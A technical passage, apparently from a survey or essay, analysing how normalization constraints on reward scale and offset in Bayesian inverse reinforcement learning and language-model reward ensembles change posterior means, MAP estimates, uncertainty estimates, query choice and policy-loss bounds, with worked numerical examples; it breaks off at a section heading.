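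Variational methods replace sampling with optimization. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) introduce AVRIL, which trains two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, and the other outputs Q-values that should predict the demonstrator's actions. The training objective favors accurate predictions, penalizes departures from the prior, and requires the reward implied by the Q-values, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), to be probable under the first network.

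AVRIL fixes β and gives the rewards a Gaussian process prior with mean zero and variance 1. Only the product of β and the prior's standard deviation affects predictions, so β = 3 with variance 1 is the same model as β = 1 with variance 9, apart from units. Chan and van der Schaar say that the outputs of an ordinary action classifier have an extra degree of freedom, which disappears once the outputs have to be Q-values. But shaping can still shift all the Q-values in a state together, so this requirement alone does not remove the freedom. The penalty for departing from the prior selects among these shifts. When the two networks agree, the penalty includes half the square of each implied reward, which pulls rewards toward zero. Chan and van der Schaar call this a sparsity regularizer, though a squared penalty shrinks all rewards and rarely makes any of them exactly zero.

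The optimization also affects how wide the posterior is. Bajgar and colleagues ran AVRIL on their nine-state grid with the same prior standard deviation of 10. Some of its reward distributions were so much narrower than the sampled ones that they had to enlarge the axis about fourfold to plot them. The true rewards of the goal and the unsafe cell were extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior. They attribute this to AVRIL's single estimate of the Q-function, which ties each reward to one set of Q-values even if others would also fit the demonstrations.

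## What the constraints do to the posterior mean

A posterior contains many reward functions, but an agent needs a single policy. The usual solution is to average the sampled rewards and plan with this posterior mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir justified this in 2007 by proving that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss under the posterior.

### The theorem and its proof

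The proof works because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Let Tπ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under a policy π. The values of all states are then

Vπ(R) = (I − γTπ)⁻¹R,

so the value of state s is a weighted sum w(s, π) · R, where each weight is the expected discounted number of visits to a state. Averaging over the posterior gives

E[Vπ(s, R)] = w(s, π) · E[R].

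The right side is the value of π when the reward is E[R]. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value from every state. The loss of π under a reward R is V∗(s, R) − Vπ(s, R). Only the second term depends on π, so the same policy also has the lowest expected loss.

Ramachandran and Amir claim more than this proof delivers. They combine the losses of different states with a p-norm and state the theorem for every p, but it holds in general only when the losses are added up (p = 1). Suppose two rewards are equally probable and the agent has to choose left or right in each of two states, with these losses:

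| State and action | Loss under reward 1 | Loss under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First state, left | 0 | 1 |
| First state, right | 1.1 | 0 |
| Second state, left | 1 | 0 |
| Second state, right | 0 | 1.1 |

An agent that plans with the mean reward goes left in both states, because its expected loss in each is 0.5 for going left and 0.55 for going right. The larger of its two losses is 1 under either reward. If it went right in the second state instead, the larger loss would be 0 under reward 1 and 1.1 under reward 2, or 0.55 on average. The theorem therefore fails for the maximum norm, and the same example shows that it fails for p = 2. For most purposes the result for the sum of the losses is enough, since it covers any fixed probabilities of starting in each state.

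### Adding up losses in common units

The more important premise is that losses under different reward functions can be added. Suppose the posterior gives probability pᵢ to reward Rᵢ, and a different normalization would have multiplied each Rᵢ by some cᵢ > 0. The mean reward changes from Σ pᵢRᵢ to Σ pᵢcᵢRᵢ. An agent that plans with the new mean behaves as if the original rewards had probabilities proportional to pᵢcᵢ. Doubling the scale of one reward has the same effect on the agent's decisions as doubling its odds against each of the others.

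The constraint sets these multipliers when the data do not determine the reward scale, as when the demonstrator is optimal or β is unknown. If β is known, the common unit comes from assuming that β is the same under all hypotheses.

An optimal demonstrator faces a single choice among four options, and there are two hypotheses about its rewards. Hypothesis A has probability 0.4 and assigns the options rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0). Hypothesis B has probability 0.6 and assigns them rewards of (0, 1, 1, 1). The table shows the effect of dividing each reward vector by its norm before averaging.

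| Norm set to 1 | Mean reward of option 1 | Mean reward of each other option | Probability of A above which option 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| L2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| L1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With the maximum norm, the agent chooses the second, third or fourth option, which are equally good, whereas with the L2 norm it chooses the first. The probabilities and the optimal choice under each hypothesis are the same in every row.

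This reversal depends on the choice of zero point for B. Subtracting 1 from every entry of B gives (−1, 0, 0, 0), which describes the same behavior and already has an L2 norm of 1. The mean reward of option 1 is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, while the other options have a mean of 0, so the agent no longer chooses option 1. B is A with its sign reversed and a constant added, and L2 normalization shrinks B only because the constant makes the vector longer.

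In practice, a change of norm would also change the two probabilities, because it changes the hidden prior over directions. Suppose A and B stand for small patches of directions of equal size, and the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 come from a uniform prior on the L2 ball. With the same data, A's probability would be 0.86 under a uniform prior on the L1 ball and 0.07 under one on the maximum-norm ball. Both effects of the L1 norm favor option 1, and both effects of the maximum norm count against it.

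Engineers who combine separately learned rewards know that the rewards may be in different units. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) normalizes the outputs of its reward models before averaging them, because their magnitudes differ. *DARC* (2026), which combines several reward models to choose among a language model's answers, subtracts each model's mean score for a prompt and divides by the standard deviation. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains a language model on two reward signals and standardizes each separately. When the signals were added first and standardized afterwards, accuracy fell, and one signal dominated the training gradient by roughly a factor of ten. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a norm constraint sets the relative scale of the rewards inside the sampler, where this choice is easy to overlook.

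### Range or variance

Economists face this problem when they add up different people's utilities, and philosophers face it when they are unsure which moral theory is right. One proposal is to weight each theory's evaluation of an option by one's credence in the theory, then choose the option with the highest total. This is the same calculation as planning with a posterior mean, and it also requires a common unit.

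The oldest answer is to give every utility function the same range, with 0 for the worst option and 1 for the best. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives this rule from axioms. It requires social preferences to satisfy the axioms of expected utility, respect unanimous preferences and treat people alike. No rule can meet these requirements while ignoring both which options are available and what people's preferences are about unavailable ones. Peitler and Schlag doubt that a good rule should ignore such context. In an example they take from Pearce, four children would get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child died of a curable illness. Preferences between these two outcomes alone do not reveal how much more is at stake for the fifth child.

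They therefore relax one of the two prohibitions at a time, so that it covers only "comparable" options. An option is comparable if every person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the others. Given enough alternatives, the only rule that then satisfies the axioms is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them up. One version scales them over the available options, and the other over all possible options. The result makes sense because a comparable option never lies outside anyone's existing range of utilities.

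*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equal variance instead, on the principle that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. In one of its cases, Sophie has 1 percent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If the two theories are given equal ranges, one lie is as bad as that outcome, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. This happens because the ban sorts all options into two groups, which makes its typical differences as large as its range, while the typical differences under utilitarianism are tiny compared with its range.

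The paper also gives a geometric argument. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on a decision, so one can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest constant function. That distance is proportional to

- the range, if one measures with the maximum norm;
- the standard deviation, with the L2 norm;
- the average absolute deviation from the median, with the L1 norm.

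These are the norms from the four-option example with the offset removed. A and B have the same range, standard deviation and deviation from the median, so all three methods select the second option. Variance scaling therefore differs from setting the raw L2 norm to 1, unless the rewards already average zero.

The paper argues for the L2 norm because it treats all directions alike, though it notes that L2 is not obviously the right distance. A second argument, which equates influence with voting power weighted by the stakes, also leads to equal variance.

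*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about the same line of research, is more favorable to range scaling. It admits that depending on the worst possible outcome seems strange, but finds that range scaling has the best formal properties of the methods it compares. In particular, adding an exact duplicate of an existing option doesn't change the range but generally changes the variance.

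The choice of scaling can change which option is selected. Suppose reward function A, with rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), has probability 0.48, and reward function C, with rewards (0, 1, 1, 0), has probability 0.52. Range scaling selects option 2. Variance scaling selects option 1, because it divides C's rewards by a larger standard deviation (0.50, against 0.43 for A). Adding a duplicate of option 1 to the list makes both standard deviations 0.49, so variance scaling then selects option 2 as well.

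However, irrelevant options can affect range scaling too. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with the objection that adding or deleting a dominated option, one that is never better than some other option, can change how range scaling ranks the rest. For instance, if the rewards are (1, 0) with probability 0.4 and (0, 1) with probability 0.6, the second option has the higher posterior mean. Now add a third option with reward 0 under the first hypothesis and −9 under the second. The second option dominates it, but it increases the second hypothesis's range from 1 to 10. After rescaling, the first option has the higher mean, 0.4 to 0.06. Variance scaling also reverses the ranking here, and *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which applies variance scaling to Q-functions, reports a particularly problematic case of this kind.

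The "options" for an inferred reward could be states, state–action pairs or whole policies. If they are states, a state that no agent can reach may set the unit for all the others. The blog post uses policies, so its unit changes with the environment.

Neither side's case carries over fully to a single demonstrator. Fairness between hypotheses is not a goal in itself, since at most one of them is true. The researcher needs to know how much the demonstrator would care about the outcome under each hypothesis, which the record of behavior does not show. A comment under *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests giving one dollar the same value under every theory, but a later comment notes that this would fail for theories that give dollars almost no value. Fixing the value of one good still seems the most promising approach when that good, such as a minute of the demonstrator's time, plausibly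 has a similar value under all the hypotheses.

### Three zeros and a decision to quit

The constraint also sets the offset of the mean reward. In the ten-state example, where the goal is worth one unit more than each other state, the average reward of an ordinary state is −0.5 under a symmetric box, −0.1 under a zero-mean Gaussian or a uniform prior on the L2 sphere, and 0 if the researcher sets that state's reward to zero. These three cases place zero at the midpoint, the mean and the median of the ten rewards, respectively, which are the constants nearest to the rewards under the maximum, L2 and L1 norms.

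Suppose an agent plans with one of these means in a new version of the task. The trip to the goal now takes n steps, each with the reward of an ordinary state, and the task ends when the agent has collected the goal's reward. The agent may also quit at any time and receive zero from then on. With an ordinary reward of b and γ = 0.9, the trip is worth

b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ(b + 1).

| Ordinary state and goal | 1 step away | 3 steps away | 10 steps away |
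|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.99 | −3.08 |
| −0.1 and 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.39 | −0.34 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

The agent quits when the value is negative. Three steps from the goal, it quits only with the box's rewards, which would also make it quit one step away. Ten steps away, it also quits with the Gaussian's rewards, and continues only if ordinary states have reward zero.

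How far the agent will travel to the goal also depends on the details of the new task. If the agent could stay at the goal and keep collecting its reward, it would make the trip from up to 6 steps away with the box's rewards and from up to 21 with the Gaussian's.

The theorem is correct. With Rmax = 1, the box constraint makes b uniform between −1 and 0, and someone who believed this should quit. But this belief comes only from the constraint, because the demonstrator could never quit.

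### Why averages of unit vectors are short

Averaging preserves some constraints. The mean of rewards in a box lies in the box, and if a state has reward zero in every sample, its mean reward is zero. Averaging does not preserve unit length, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel.

For instance, take two features, an optimal demonstrator and a uniform prior on the circle. One observed choice between two options rules out half of the circle. The components of the remaining vectors along the edge of the half-circle cancel, and the average component along its middle is

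(1/π) ∫ cos θ dθ = 2/π ≈ 0.64,

where θ runs from −π/2 to π/2. The mean vector points to the middle of the half-circle and has length 0.64. If further choices narrow the posterior to a quarter of the circle, the length rises to 0.90. With 64 features instead of two, a single choice leaves half of a much larger sphere, and the mean has a length of only about 0.10.

The squared length of the posterior mean is the average cosine of the angle between two independent draws from the posterior, so a longer mean indicates that the samples point in more similar directions.

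Rescaling the posterior mean to length 1 does not change its optimal policy, but it can change the agent's decision when the agent weighs the inferred reward against something with fixed units. Suppose the posterior is uniform on the half-circle around the first feature, and the agent can produce one unit of that feature at a known penalty of 0.8. The expected reward is 0.64, so the agent should not produce it. With the rescaled mean, the agent would expect a reward of 1 and produce it.

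The same applies when a robot serves several people. If it knows Alice's weight vector exactly but Bob's only to within a half-circle, acting on its best guess gives Bob an expected reward of 0.64, while Alice gets 1. Adding the raw means reflects this difference, so the robot helps Alice first. Renormalizing both means treats the guess about Bob as certain. One might still renormalize so that people the robot has observed less don't count for less, but then the robot no longer maximizes their expected total reward.

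### When the mean contradicts the demonstrations

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the posterior mean can lead to behavior that contradicts the demonstrations, because it averages over infinitely many reward functions that are inconsistent with the data. They instead propose the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single reward function with the highest posterior density. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the objection.

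Their example is a chain of five states with rewards (0.1, 0, 0, 0, 1) and γ = 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the first state. The optimal policy is to try to move right in every state, and the data contain this action for every state. The three middle rewards are known, and the two end rewards have Gaussian priors with standard deviation 1, centered on their true values. Even so, an agent that plans with the posterior mean takes the returning action in the first state. With a uniform prior, it does so in the second state too. Planning with the MAP estimate gives the optimal policy under both priors.

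A normalization constraint causes much of the problem. Choi and Kim also require the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. This truncates their priors and shifts the means, which they overlook when they write that the prior mean equals the true reward. The first state's prior mean becomes 0.47 instead of 0.1, and the last state's becomes 0.54 instead of 1. Moving right from the first state is optimal only if the last state's reward is at least 3.9 times the first's (assuming that an agent stays put when it tries to move past either end). The true ratio is 10, but the ratio of the prior means is 1.2, and under the uniform prior it is 1. In this example, the ratio of the means therefore starts well below 3.9, and the data have to raise it.

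The objection also depends on noise in the model of the demonstrator. The rewards that make a complete policy optimal are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which Choi and Kim write out. If several rewards satisfy these inequalities, so does their average, even after each has been multiplied by its own positive constant. So if the demonstrator is optimal and the record is complete, the mean cannot contradict the demonstrations under any norm, and the norm matters only when the agent has to act in a new environment. With a softmax likelihood, the posterior also includes rewards that violate the inequalities, and a few observations may not outweigh them.

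Even then, the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the lowest expected loss under that posterior. A researcher who finds this policy absurd has reason to doubt the prior or the noise model, and switching to the MAP estimate changes neither.

Their experiments support MAP less uniformly than they say. They compared MAP with the posterior mean in gridworlds, using four combinations of grid size and number of features, and describe MAP as consistently better. It was better under a Gaussian prior that matched the true weights. Under a uniform prior, the MAP weights were farther from the truth in all four cases, and in one case the MAP policy's loss was much larger, at 1.63 against 0.35. MAP did better in a simulated car race with an expert who liked high speed. The expert needed about 20 steps to reach the goal, while the MAP policy needed 25 and the policy for the posterior mean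 needed 33.

Ramachandran and Amir considered the MAP estimate but preferred the posterior mean, because a posterior over rewards typically has several peaks and the highest one may not be representative.

### The highest point depends on the coordinates

MAP estimation avoids the problem of adding up losses because it doesn't require comparing one reward function's losses with another's. In the four-option example, it selects hypothesis B whatever the norm. But rewards usually form a continuum, and which reward function has the highest posterior density depends on the coordinates.

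Suppose an optimal demonstrator has two positive weights, and the posterior for the angle of the weight vector is a bell curve centered on 45 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians (17 degrees), cut off at 0 and 90 degrees. On the unit circle, the most probable reward gives both features equal weight. The researcher can express the same beliefs about the demonstrator by fixing w₁ = 1 and treating the ratio t = w₂/w₁ as the unknown. The density of t is the density of the angle times 1/(1 + t²). This factor moves the peak to t = 0.76, so the first feature seems to matter more. Fixing w₂ = 1 also leaves the beliefs unchanged, but it puts the peak at w₁ = 0.76, so the second feature seems to matter more.

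After a linear change of coordinates, the posterior mean and peak still describe the same rewards as before. Dividing by a norm or by one of the weights is not linear, so it can change which rewards they describe.

MAP estimation does not determine the offset either. With a box prior in the ten-state task, the posterior density is constant along each offset line inside the box, so every point on a whole line segment maximizes it. Choi and Kim find the MAP estimate by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the reward in the direction in which the posterior rises fastest. This direction has no component along the offset, so the average reward stays the same throughout the search unless the search reaches a bound. The agent's decision to quit would then depend on how the programmer initialized the search.

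### Mean and MAP scores in Atari games

Brown and colleagues trained agents on both estimates from the same Bayesian REX posterior. Each score is an average over 30 games.

| Game | Mean reward | MAP reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 |
| Breakout | 390.7 | 393.1 |
| Enduro | 487.7 | 135.0 |
| Seaquest | 734.7 | 606.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,118.8 | 961.3 |

The mean did better in three of the five games. Only the differences in Enduro and Seaquest are clearly larger than chance would produce in 30 episodes, given how much scores vary between episodes, and differences between training runs could add noise.

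These scores are weak evidence about normalization, because both estimates come from samples on the same L2 sphere. One possible explanation for the Enduro scores is that at least 53 of the 64 weight dimensions do not affect the likelihood. Averaging the samples largely cancels their components in those dimensions, whereas the single most probable sample keeps its own. An agent trained on that sample would then pursue some rewards that no ranking supports.

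Testing the norm's effect directly would take fairly little compute. One could divide the same posterior samples by their L1 norm, their L2 norm or the standard deviation of the returns they assign, average each rescaled set, and train one agent on each average. Since the samples and their probabilities would be identical, any consistent difference between the agents' scores would come from the scaling alone.

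## What the constraints do to uncertainty estimates

The spread of a posterior can help decide which question to ask the demonstrator next, or whether to trust a learned policy. That spread includes differences between rewards that more data would resolve, as well as differences in offset or scale that no amount of data can resolve.

Let u be the equivalence class, as before. The posterior variance of a state's reward is

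Var[R(s) | D] = Var[ E[R(s) | u] | D ] + E[ Var[R(s) | u] | D ].

The first term is the variation between classes, which shrinks to zero as the data identify the class. The second is the variation within classes. Data cannot change the distribution within a class, so this term can change only when the class probabilities change.

In the ten-state task, the rewards have independent Gaussian priors with variance σ². Of each reward's prior variance, 0.9σ² is between classes and 0.1σ² is within them. The within-class part equals the variance of the average reward. After unlimited demonstrations, only the rewards' common offset remains uncertain, so every reward still has variance 0.1σ² and the ten rewards are perfectly correlated.

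Under a box prior, the variance within a class depends on the class, and data can increase the average variance. With Rmax = 1, this average is 0.015 before any data, because the box favors classes with a large reward range, which have little room to shift. For the class in the goal example, the variance is 1/12, or 0.083. A researcher who learns this demonstrator's preferences perfectly therefore ends up with more than five times as much within-class variance as before. With Rmax = 100, the standard deviation of every state's reward would settle at 57, although the goal is worth only one unit more than the other states.

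### What each constraint removes or relocates

If the researcher subtracts state 1's reward from every draw, state 1 has variance 0 and its uncertainty moves to the other nine states, which each have variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². As with a baseline action, the shared term gives those nine rewards a pairwise correlation of 1/2. Subtracting each draw's average instead removes exactly the within-class part, leaving each state with variance 0.9σ² and a correlation of −1/9 between any two states.

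| Constraint | Variance of state 1 | Variance of another state | Variance of their difference | Variance of a free state after unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | σ² | σ² | 2σ² | 0.1σ² |
| State 1 at zero, by projection | 0 | 2σ² | 2σ² | 0 |
| State 1 at zero, by conditioning | 0 | σ² | σ² | 0 |
| Average at zero | 0.9σ² | 0.9σ² | 2σ² | 0 |

The column for differences shows which constraints alter beliefs about the demonstrator. Projection never changes that column. Conditioning on a reward of zero for state 1 halves the uncertainty about how that state compares with any other, before any demonstration.

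Statisticians face the same choice when they estimate the strengths of items from paired comparisons. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that requiring the strengths to sum to zero minimizes the sum of their variances. This is because, in every draw, the average is the constant that minimizes the sum of squared deviations. In one of the paper's examples, the uncertainty of a badly chosen reference item carries over to the others. In the ten-state task, the variances add up to 9σ² with a zero average and 18σ² with state 1 at zero. The paper strongly recommends the sum constraint, which is sensible for anyone who reads variances one at a time, but each difference between states has the same uncertainty under either constraint.

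### Choosing the next question

A normalization constraint can mislead a learner that always queries the state with the largest variance, because the constraint changes how variance is distributed across states. If all states have equal variance before the constraint is applied, a learner that fixes state 1's reward at zero would query any state except state 1, while for a learner that fixes the average reward, all states would tie.

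The error matters more when the states' variances differ. Suppose each state's uncertainty comes from a separate unknown fact about that state, which could be learned by asking a question. The variance is 4σ² for state 1, 2σ² for state 2 and σ² for each of the other eight.

| Constraint, by projection | State 1 | State 2 | Each other free state | The learner asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4σ² | 2σ² | σ² | State 1 |
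| State 1 at zero | 0 | 6σ² | 5σ² | State 2 |
| State 3 at zero | 5σ² | 3σ² | 2σ² | State 1 |
| Average at zero | 3.34σ² | 1.74σ² | 0.94σ² | State 1 |

The variance of the difference in reward, summed over all 45 pairs of states, is 126σ². Querying state 1 would remove 36σ² of this, while querying state 2 would remove only 18σ². The learner that fixes state 1 at zero still queries state 2 and will never query state 1.

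Expected information gain avoids this problem. The joint entropy of the nine free rewards falls by 1.78 nats after a question about state 1 and by 1.43 after one about state 2, whichever state the researcher fixed. Changing the fixed state transforms the rewards linearly, which adds the same constant to the entropy before and after the question. This holds only for the joint entropy. If a learner sums the entropies of the individual rewards instead, the result again depends on which state is fixed.

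Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a criterion based on how much the robot stands to lose. Their method, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior, and find the policy that is optimal for the most probable one.
2. In every state, compute this policy's loss V∗(s) − Vπ(s) under each sampled reward.
3. Take a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th. This is the state's value-at-risk.
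4. Ask the demonstrator what to do in the state with the highest value-at-risk, update the posterior, and repeat until the highest value falls below a threshold.

An older method than ActiveVaR queries the states where the posterior is most uncertain about the right action. That uncertainty is constant within each class, so no offset can distort it, but it doesn't reflect the consequences of a wrong action. In a small gridworld, the older method makes two queries about states next to a blue cell, although the robot cannot avoid blue from there. ActiveVaR's second query is about a state next to a yellow cell. In another gridworld with few rewards, random queries took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

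Offsets and shaping change V∗(s) and Vπ(s) by the same amount, so they cancel from the loss. Scale does not cancel, so when the data don't determine it, the choice of norm can determine the next question. Suppose the robot could collect one unit of one feature in state A, and one unit of each of three other features in state B. The current policy declines both. There is an 80 percent chance that all four weights are negative and declining is right, a 10 percent chance that the first weight is positive and the others are zero, and a 10 percent chance that all four are positive and equal.

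The value-at-risk in state A is 1 under the L1, L2 and maximum norms. In state B it is 0.75 under L1, 1.5 under L2 and 3 under the maximum norm. The robot therefore asks about A under the L1 norm and about B under the other two, even though the probabilities are the same in all three cases.

### Percentages of what?

A threshold such as 0.01 is hard to choose when the units of reward are arbitrary. Brown, Cui and Niekum suggest dividing the loss by V∗(s), so that a user can ask for a policy within 5 percent of the optimum. The resulting ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the reward but, unlike the original loss, it changes when a constant is added to every reward.

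In the ten-state example with γ = 0.9, consider a policy that stays in an ordinary state forever. Its loss is 9 for every offset b, but V∗(s) = 10b + 9, so the normalized loss is

| Reward b of an ordinary state | −1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss divided by V∗ | −900% | undefined | 225% | 100% | 4.3% |

With b = 20, the worst possible policy meets the 5 percent standard, and with b = −1, the same policy seems better than optimal. Under a box prior with Rmax = 1 and unlimited data, b is uniform between −1 and 0. The 95th percentile of the normalized loss is 1,800 percent, although the unnormalized loss is known exactly.

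Dividing a policy's loss by the loss of a fixed comparison policy would remove both ambiguities. A policy that picks among the ten moves at random loses 8.1, so staying put loses 1.11 times as much as acting randomly, for every b and every scale. The ratio is unstable when all policies earn nearly the same reward, because random behavior then loses almost nothing.

The robot experiment in the same paper avoids reward units. A robot learns where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table, and the loss is the distance between the best position under a sampled reward and the position the robot would choose. Scaling the reward or adding a constant does not change the best position. The threshold is then a distance, which ordinary users can judge.

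### Upper bounds on policy loss

Brown and Niekum had earlier used value-at-risk to bound a policy's loss, averaged over starting states. They sort the losses under the sampled rewards and report one slightly above the percentile they want, to allow for the limited number of samples. Their gridworld settings leave 495 samples, so the 95 percent confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 478th smallest loss. This confidence level covers only sampling error, not a badly chosen prior or a wrong model of the demonstrator. The bound often fell below the true loss when they assumed too high a rationality parameter.

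Rescaling the weights would rescale the loss, so the loss figure has meaning only when the weights' L1 norm is fixed. Under that constraint, the rewards of any two cells in the gridworlds differ by at most 1. The starting cell's reward is the same for every policy, so with γ = 0.9 the loss cannot exceed 9.

This maximum matters for their comparison with an older theoretical guarantee.

| Demonstrations | Bound on the 95th percentile | Older guarantee |
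|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

Brown and Niekum describe their bounds as two to three orders of magnitude tighter than the older guarantee. But the older guarantee stays above 9 until there are about 250 demonstrations, and until then it is weaker than the bound that the norm constraint alone implies. It is fairer to compare the new bound with the largest possible loss. A single demonstration brings the bound down to about a tenth of that loss, which is still a good result.

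In a driving simulator, the bound correctly ranks three policies after one demonstration of safe driving. It is 0.85 for a policy that avoids collisions, 1.09 for one that ignores other cars, and 2.44 for one that tries to hit them. But nobody can convert 2.44 into a number of collisions, because the weight on a collision differs from one sampled reward to the next.

The norm also turns uncertainty about the offset into uncertainty about the loss, as in the gridworlds with eight terrains. The driving reward has one feature for each of five lanes and one for collisions. For a driver who cares only about collisions, adding 0.2 to every lane weight does not change any decision in an endless drive, but it raises the sum of the absolute weights from 1 to 2, so normalization halves every loss.

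In the ten-state example under a unit L2 norm with β unknown, the loss from staying in an ordinary state lies between 7.6 and 9.5 with 95 percent probability, even after unlimited demonstrations.

A worst-case bound depends even more directly on the norm. Brown and Niekum use as a baseline the largest loss that any weight vector of unit norm could produce, given the differences between the policy's feature totals and the demonstrator's. This bound is the largest absolute difference under the L1 norm, the Euclidean length of the vector of differences under the L2 norm, and the sum of the absolute differences under the maximum norm. For a policy that falls one unit short on each of four features, the bounds are 1, 2 and 4, respectively.

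### Worst cases need a reference point

Offsets cancel from policy loss because it compares a policy with the best policy under the same sampled reward. They do affect worst-case calculations on the rewards themselves, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) found in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, and infer a posterior over the true weights w. Their Proposition 1 states that this posterior does not change if someone adds a constant vector φ₀ to the features in the training environment. The shift adds w·φ₀ to the reward of every trajectory. This offset varies with w, and the evidence cannot determine it. It does not affect planning with the mean reward, but it can change which action has the best worst case. Suppose action 1 beats action 2 by 10 units under nine sampled rewards and loses by 0.1 under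 a tenth. If action 2 has reward zero in every sample, the worst case is −0.1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so a cautious agent picks action 2. If action 1 has reward zero instead, the worst cases are 0 and −10, and the agent picks action 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point. They tried setting to zero the reward of the initial state, the reward of average behavior in training, or a quantity that reflects the total reward available. Average behavior in training worked best in their gridworlds, though they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

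The 5 percent quantile that Brown and colleagues report for Bayesian REX also bounds a return without comparing it to anything. For four styles of play in the racing game Enduro, each lasting 3,325 steps, the results were:

| Style of play | Mean return | 5 percent quantile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving well | 246.7 | −113.2 | 359.9 |
| Alternately passing and falling back | 230.0 | −130.4 | 360.4 |
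| Staying beside the last car | 190.8 | −160.6 | 351.4 |
| Ramming other cars | 148.4 | −214.3 | 362.7 |

The last column, which is calculated from the other two, is nearly constant. The quantile therefore ranks these games almost exactly as the mean does and adds little information about risk. The four human games of Beam Rider show the same pattern, with gaps between 5.8 and 6.6.

One likely explanation is that the four games share most of their uncertainty. They last equally long and show much the same scenery, so uncertainty about the reward for an ordinary moment of driving would shift their returns together and cancel out of the differences between them. Equal gaps could also arise from separate uncertainties of similar size. The distribution of the differences would distinguish the two explanations, and computing it takes one subtraction per posterior sample.

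More data clearly reduced some of the uncertainty. In Breakout, the policy trained on the most probable reward had a mean return of 98.2 and a 5 percent quantile of −370.2, although it played far better than any demonstration. Brown and colleagues then added one game played by this policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and the idle game described earlier. The mean rose to 606.8 and the quantile to 289.1.

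### Free offsets in reward models for language

Developers of language models train reward models on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities, and the constant can be different for each prompt.

Researchers often train several such models, or several output heads on one model, and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) observes that taking the median or minimum of the scores is meaningless if each model has a different offset. It therefore penalizes the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair. If all pairs of answers to a prompt occur equally often, the penalty is smallest when the offset makes the average score zero. This is the zero-average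 constraint from the ten-state task, applied to each prompt separately.

Two papers from 2026 use the same penalty. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which uses uncertainty to choose which answers to compare, explains that the penalty stops the output heads from drifting apart, so that their variance reflects genuine uncertainty. *RewardUQ*, which compares uncertainty methods for reward models, includes the penalty in its ensemble of output heads.

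*RewardUQ* gives each answer an interval around its mean score and counts a preference as confident if the two intervals do not overlap. Centering can change the result. Suppose every head scores one answer 2 points above another, which means people prefer it 88 percent of the time. If the heads' offsets have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the intervals extend one standard deviation each way, the intervals overlap. The bounds on the preference probability are then 27 and 99 percent, even though every head gives 88 percent. After centering, both bounds are 88 percent.

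The calibration measure in *RewardUQ* would not reveal this problem. It penalizes a bound only when the true frequency lies outside it, so needlessly wide intervals get a perfect score. Such intervals do reduce the number of confident correct predictions, and the paper's overall ranking rewards those predictions.

Centering also changes measured disagreement when the heads have no offset problem. If the scores of two answers have independent errors with variance σ², centering the pair halves the variance of each score, while centering ten such answers reduces it by only a tenth. An answer's measured uncertainty therefore depends on how many others a researcher compares it with. The interval rule gives the right width for the difference between the scores of an exactly centered pair, because the two errors are equal and opposite. Before centering, when the errors are independent, it gives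 intervals 41 percent too wide.

The penalty applies only to training prompts, so heads with the same offset on those prompts may still have different offsets on new ones. Computing the variance of the difference between two answers' rewards is safer because it needs no centering.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for the same answer varied widely. They also examined the variance of differences between rewards, to rule out the possibility that the models' scores were merely shifted relative to each other. Their method for training a language model penalizes changes in the probability of answers with uncertain scores, and it treats the errors in different answers' scores as independent.

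Assuming independent errors can make a shared offset count towards the uncertainty estimate when it shouldn't. If training makes some answers to a prompt more likely, it makes others less likely by the same total, so an offset shared by all the answers cannot affect the expected change in reward. But the assumption treats the offset's variance as separate noise in every answer. If each score has an error variance of 1 of its own and the offset adds 3, then in the formula that Banerjee and colleagues derive for the best policy, the log odds between two answers move only a quarter as far from their starting point as they should. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt before computing the variances would remove most of this unnecessary caution.

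### What validation can detect

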